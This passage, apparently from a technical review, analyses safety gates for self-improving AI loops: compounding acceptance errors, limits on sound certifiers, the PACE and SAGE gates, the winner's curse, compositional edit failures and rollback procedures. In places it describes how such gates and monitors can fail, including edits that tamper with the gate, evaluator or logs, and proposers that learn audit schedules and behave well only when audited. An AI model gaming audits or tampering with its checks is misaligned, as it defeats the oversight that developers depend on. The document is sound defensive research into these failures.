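The company can therefore keep a measurement out of the score used to accept edits and hide the result from the proposer, but have people stop the loop if the harm rate rises. The measurement stays more trustworthy because no edit was accepted for doing well on it. However, this outside check doesn't block individual edits, and damage may occur before anyone looks at the result. If people repeatedly use the check to choose between versions, it becomes part of the selection too. For serious effects, a company can put a hard limit in the gate and use an outside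 check on different tasks to test whether the limit still works.

### How errors add up

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 1 per cent of unsafe proposals. After 100 unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one has passed is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

After 500 changes, the total risk is over 99 per cent. To keep it low in a run of unlimited length, the gate has to become stricter over time.

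Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$th unsafe proposal. The chance that it ever accepts one is at most the sum of all the $\delta_n$. If $\delta_n = 0.01/n^2$, that sum is $0.01 \times \pi^2/6 \approx 0.016$, and this bound holds however long the run lasts.

By the hundredth unsafe proposal, this gate may accept only one in a million. According to the $3/n$ bound, proving that it is so reliable would take about three million unsafe test proposals, all rejected. The gate would also block most improvements. Suppose it measures one number for each proposal, and this number follows a normal distribution that is one standard deviation higher for safe proposals than for unsafe ones. The best gate accepts everything above a threshold, with these results:

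| Unsafe proposals accepted | Safe proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001% | 0.009% |

If each step offers one safe and one unsafe proposal, a gate with $\delta_n = 0.01/n^2$ accepts, on average, about 0.25 safe proposals in total over an endless run, so leaving the system unchanged would probably be better.

### Bounded risk and unlimited improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns this conflict into two conditions. Let $t_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts a safe proposal at step $n$. The conditions are

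$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} t_n = \infty.$$

The expected number of unsafe acceptances stays finite, even in an endless run, if the sum of $\delta_n$ is finite. If the sum of $t_n$ is infinite, the system keeps accepting safe changes indefinitely, and Scrivens counts all of them as useful.

His main theorem concerns gates that classify proposals by some measured features. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of those features for safe and unsafe proposals, and let $A$ be the region the gate accepts. Then

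$$t = \int_A \frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\, dP^- \;\le\; C\,\delta^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1,$$

by Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product. For the two normal distributions above, one valid version is $t \le e\,\delta^{2/3}$. If $\delta_n$ shrinks as $1/n^2$, the bound on $t_n$ shrinks as $1/n^{4/3}$, which has a finite sum. The two conditions therefore can't both hold.

The theorem assumes that the distributions overlap, so that no combination of features occurs only among safe proposals. It covers allowances that shrink at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. An allowance of $1/(n \ln^2 n)$ shrinks more slowly but also has a finite sum, and Scrivens acknowledges that an ideal gate using it could meet both conditions.

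He also calculates a limit for finite runs. If the $\delta_n$ add up to $B$ over $N$ steps, and the distributions are normal and $\Delta_s$ standard deviations apart, the expected number of accepted safe proposals is at most

$$N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta_s\big).$$

With $B = 1$ and $\Delta_s = 1$, that is about 9 in 100 steps, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. With a separation of $\Delta_s = 3$, the same formula allows about 40,000 in a million steps, so better features can keep a classifier useful for a very long time, even though the limit still exists.

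In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifiers on a neural controller with 240 parameters, and none met both conditions. He measured a separation below 0.1 standard deviations in three physical control systems. These results are discouraging for gates that judge raw parameters, but they don't establish how well a gate can distinguish safe from unsafe edits to a prompt or program. The theorem also assumes continuous parameters, while edits to a harness are discrete. Scrivens lists discrete changes, short runs and updates restricted in advance among the cases his results may not cover.

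### Staying close to a verified system

Scrivens proposes a gate that accepts only small changes to a system that people have already verified. For a robot controller with parameters $\theta_0$, let $m$ be the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. Suppose that changing the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the robot's path by at most $Ld$. The gate accepts new parameters $\theta$ if

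$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path then moves by less than $m$, so the robot can't hit anything in those scenarios. The accepted parameters form a ball around $\theta_0$ that contains no unsafe system. This gate avoids the theorem because the overlap assumption is false inside the ball. Its advantage comes from the extra knowledge of $\theta_0$, $m$ and $L$, and a classifier with the same knowledge could use the same rule.

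A single ball also limits how far the system can improve, even if the gate accepts infinitely many changes inside it. To go further, someone has to verify a new system inside the ball and draw another ball around that system. Scrivens reports a chain of 42 such moves during LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, which covered 234 times the radius of one ball. He detected no safety violation in 200 steps. Each move requires a full safety test, and if that test sometimes passes an unsafe system, errors add up over the chain as they did before.

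The guarantee also depends on $L$, which Scrivens estimated for the language models and multiplied by five for safety. He can calculate a proven bound for large models, but for one of Qwen-7B's size the resulting ball is only large enough for about two training steps. In a test on GPT-2, "safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. Perplexity doesn't measure flattery, so a model could pass this test and still have learned to flatter its users.

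### Why no automatic gate is always right

"The Self-Improvement Problem" proves a different limit, which doesn't depend on statistics. No total computable certifier can be both sound and complete. Such a certifier is a program $V(p,q)$ that always finishes and either accepts or rejects the replacement of program $p$ by program $q$. It is sound if it accepts only true improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

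The proof uses a very simple measure of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0. Now build a program $q$ that runs the certifier on the pair $(p,q)$ and does the opposite of what the verdict requires:

$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(p,q) \text{ accepts} \\ 1 & \text{if } V(p,q) \text{ rejects.} \end{cases}$$

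A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the certifier accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement, so the certifier isn't sound. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement, so the certifier isn't complete.

The argument also rules out gates that use randomness and give the wrong answer at most a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code may stop a proposer from constructing $q$, but $q$ still exists. The paper acknowledges that the result for certifiers is close to Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. The paper also proves that a gate can't reliably find even one improvement among the proposals of every possible proposer.

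This is a worst-case result, and it leaves several practical options open:

- The gate can require a proof of improvement, as a Gödel machine does. It then accepts only true improvements, but misses infinitely many others.
- The gate can run each program for a fixed time and examine a fixed number of proposals. It can then be right about every one of them, as measured by the time-limited score. The program $q$ no longer causes trouble, because running the gate inside itself would take longer than the time limit.
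- People can make some of the decisions. The theorem concerns only computable procedures, so it doesn't apply to human judgement, but it gives no reason to think that people will judge correctly either.

A time limit on the evaluation creates another side effect that the score leaves out, as in the earlier example where a system came to solve fewer tasks but solved them faster. The paper's remedy is to use a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeat the evaluation with a longer one.

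### A test that can stop at any time

Most gates used in practice aim to reduce errors caused by noise. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, an independent researcher, compares the parent and child on the same tasks and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. The remaining tasks work like a betting game. The gate starts with a wealth of $E = 1$ and bets half of it on the child each time:

$$E \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1.5\,E & \text{if only the child succeeds} \\ 0.5\,E & \text{if only the parent succeeds.} \end{cases}$$

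The gate accepts the child as soon as the wealth $E$ reaches 20. If the child is no better than the parent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $E$ ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. This holds even if the gate checks $E$ after every task and can stop at any point.

Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. With one loss, the child needs ten wins. A significance test with a fixed number of tasks can accept a child after five wins without a loss. PACE requires more evidence because it allows testing to stop at any time.

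ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models that answered school mathematics questions. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a greedy gate accepted an average of 3.4 edits per run, and 42 per cent of them didn't raise accuracy on a separate set of questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement, and both gates produced the same gain in accuracy. When no large improvement was available, greedy gates accepted 13 to 21 edits per run and PACE accepted fewer than one. Only the weakest model lost much accuracy from the extra edits, about 5 percentage points.

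These experiments had three to five runs each, and an ordinary paired test did as well as PACE in the main comparison. PACE can also miss smaller gains. When the harmful instruction was milder, it kept 0.14 of a possible 0.18 improvement in accuracy, while the greedy gate kept all of it.

The 5 per cent guarantee applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. Testing 100 useless candidates could produce as many as five wrong acceptances on average. A developer could shrink the error allowance for the $n$th candidate in proportion to $1/n^2$ so that the total stays at 5 per cent. The hundredth candidate would then have to raise $E$ to about 329,000, which takes 32 wins in a row, and ZayxShawn's test set had only 40 questions.

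### Counting what an edit breaks

The gate in Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, combines a weight, a hard limit and a significance test. Let $w$ be the number of tasks that the child solves and the parent doesn't, and $\ell$ the number that only the parent solves. If the parent solves $n_S$ tasks, the gate accepts the child only if

$$w - \lambda \ell > 0, \qquad \frac{\ell}{n_S} \le \tau, \qquad \Pr\Big[\text{Bin}\Big(w + \ell,\, \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big) \ge w\Big] < \alpha.$$

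The weight $\lambda$ is at least 1, so breaking a working task counts at least as much as fixing a broken one. The limit $\tau$ caps the share of working tasks that an edit may break. In the last condition, Bin is the number of wins that chance would produce if the edit only broke even.

Suppose a parent solves 50 tasks, and an edit fixes 20 others but breaks 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the edit has a net gain of 15, and a result at least this good would occur by chance only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If $\tau = 0.05$, the gate still rejects the edit, because the edit breaks 10 per cent of the tasks the parent solved.

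Wang and colleagues tested SAGE with four language models on five benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4, the share of working tasks broken by accepted edits fell from 42.8 per cent to zero on a set of questions about office documents. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and beat a greedy gate by an average of 8.7 points. Comparing the two systems task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test accounted for the rest.

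SAGE needs tasks with right and wrong answers, and its error guarantee covers only one comparison at a time. It can detect a loss only if some task depends on what the edit broke.

*DoppelVet* (2026) addresses updates that a loop's usual verifier cannot distinguish but that differ in safety. It adds a comparative safety check before an update becomes permanent. With this check, the share of runs in which safety got worse at some point over ten generations fell from 30.4 to 0.4 per cent. The result is promising for side effects that the check can detect.

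Stricter gates usually also reject more good edits. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that a set of safeguards cut harmful acceptances from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 per cent.

### Why the best score is too high

A loop often generates several edits and keeps the one with the best result. That result is usually too high because the edit may have had a lucky measurement, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If none of the edits has an effect and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of four will appear about 5.1 points better than the parent on average, and the best of 16 about 8.8 points better.

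*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much selection scores overstated performance in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each generation produced four rewrites, which the loop compared on the same small set of tasks every time. Hu and Tang then checked the results on 600 other tasks. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In one test, the prompt optimiser GEPA started from a good program and used 16 validation tasks. Its reported gains were 25 points on two benchmarks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

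Choosing the best of several candidates also invalidates the guarantees of PACE and similar tests. If each of four useless candidates has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 19 per cent. Reusing the same tasks in later generations adds more error, because the current system may have been accepted through luck on those tasks.

In a preregistered study, none of the stricter gates reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. A gate that chose a candidate on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower on average, though that difference could be due to chance. A standard significance test missed most of the available gain on one benchmark. Hu and Tang suggest that greedy loops may start accepting fewer changes on their own, because a system that scored high by luck is hard to beat, but they didn't establish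 that this is the cause.

This conflicts with the results for SAGE. One study edited short instructions, while the other edited longer skill documents, and edits to the longer documents often broke tasks that had been working. A developer therefore can't assume that a stricter gate will produce a more accurate system. A stricter gate may still be worth using for safety, because every unnecessary edit could cause a side effect, including a masked deletion accepted by chance.

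Hu and Tang's most useful remedy was to score the original and current instructions after 19 generations on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This took about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. The reported gain was no longer exaggerated on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, and confirming one would take several hundred tasks.

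### Edits that do harm only together

Even when a gate correctly accepts each edit as harmless on its own, the edits together can make the system harmful. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a rule that members of an authorised group may use any stored bank account. One edit to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and another edit stores an account in the memory. Either edit is harmless without the other, but together they let Bob use the account.

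To find such cases, they tested pairs of edits on an agent based on Qwen3-32B, running it with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the agent was safe and still useful with neither edit and with each edit alone. None of the edits came from an attacker.

| Benchmark | Pairs that were safe separately | Harmful together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
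| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

They also found 18 sets of three edits that did harm even though each edit and each pair of edits was safe. The failure rates vary too much between benchmarks to predict how often another system would fail, but these failures can clearly happen without an attack.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, prompts and tools each have $n$ stored items, there are $3n^2 + n^3$ ways to combine one item from each of two or all three components. That is 1,300 combinations for $n = 10$ and 9,200 for $n = 20$. With 20 items of each kind, adding one more creates 440 new combinations.

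Testing the whole child is better than testing the edit in isolation, since the child contains all the earlier edits. But the test reveals the problem only if some task involves both edits at once, such as a request by Bob to pay a bill. Zhang and colleagues therefore check combinations while the agent is running. Their monitor records items that could interact and checks any action involving a suspicious combination before the action takes effect. The monitor checked 20 to 34 per cent of actions, and the remaining failure rate was at most 1.27 per cent. It relies on a language model to predict some of the interactions, so it can miss a combination that the model wrongly classifies as harmless.

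### Rolling back and auditing again

Some bad edits will get through any of these gates, so a developer needs a way to undo them. Rolling back means restoring an earlier version, and re-auditing means repeating the full safety examination even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. The triggers below for either step are practical inferences from the failures above, not results of an experiment on rollback.

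| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The system causes serious harm, or repeated tests confirm that it exceeds a hard limit | Roll back |
| An edit changes the gate, evaluator, logs or stored versions without permission | Roll back |
| The outside check shows a loss larger than its measurement error | Roll back |
| The model, proposer, tools, permissions or typical tasks change | Re-audit before accepting another edit |
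| The score keeps rising but the outside check doesn't | Re-audit |
| The number of tested edits reaches a limit chosen in advance | Re-audit |

A developer can calculate the limit in the last row from the gate's error rate. If the gate accepts at most 5 per cent of useless edits and the developer will tolerate one wrong acceptance on average, the limit is 20 tested edits.

A change of proposer is on the list because it can alter every later edit. Pu and colleagues note that a revised improvement procedure may invalidate earlier safety checks and change the auditing and rollback procedures. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two systems that respond differently to a later edit but agree on everything in the first round, including the first accepted child, so no test in that round could tell them apart.

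Before the loop starts, the developer should arrange to store each version somewhere the system can't write to. A complete version includes the code, prompts, memory, model weights and permissions. Recording what each acceptance assumed, for example that the agent had no email tool, also helps. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a loop can keep updates whose safety assumptions no longer hold in a new setting.

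A rollback can then follow these steps:

1. Stop the system and the loop, and save the logs before anything overwrites them.
2. Restore the last version that passed a full audit. The immediate parent may already contain half of a harmful combination. If that version is no longer safe to run, keep the system switched off.
3. Undo what the bad version did elsewhere. Cancel its scheduled jobs, withdraw the permissions it gained, and remove any notes or training data it wrote. Don't rely on later edits to do this, because they didn't remove the insecure instruction in the Hyperagents experiment.
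4. Find the edit responsible. If the fault stays once it has appeared, testing the middle version and repeating this on the half that contains the change finds it among 64 edits in six tests. If two edits caused the harm together, this search finds only the later one, so test that edit without the others as well.
5. Treat every later edit as a new proposal. It passed as a change to a different parent, and it may depend on the edit that is now missing.
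6. Add the failure to the gate's tests, and use new tasks for the next outside check.

A re-audit should compare the current system with the original as well as with its parent. Suppose each edit makes the agent's logs 1 per cent less complete, and the gate flags only losses of 2 per cent or more. No comparison with a parent would reveal a loss large enough to flag, but after 20 edits the logs would have lost about 18 per cent of their information. The audit should also repeat the removal of safeguards, update the table of pathways, test recent edits in combination and allow more time per task than the gate does.

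If a proposer can learn when these audits happen, its edits may come to do well during audits and worse between them. "The Self-Improvement Problem" leaves open how fast losses could grow under a known schedule, so holding some audits at random times is safer.
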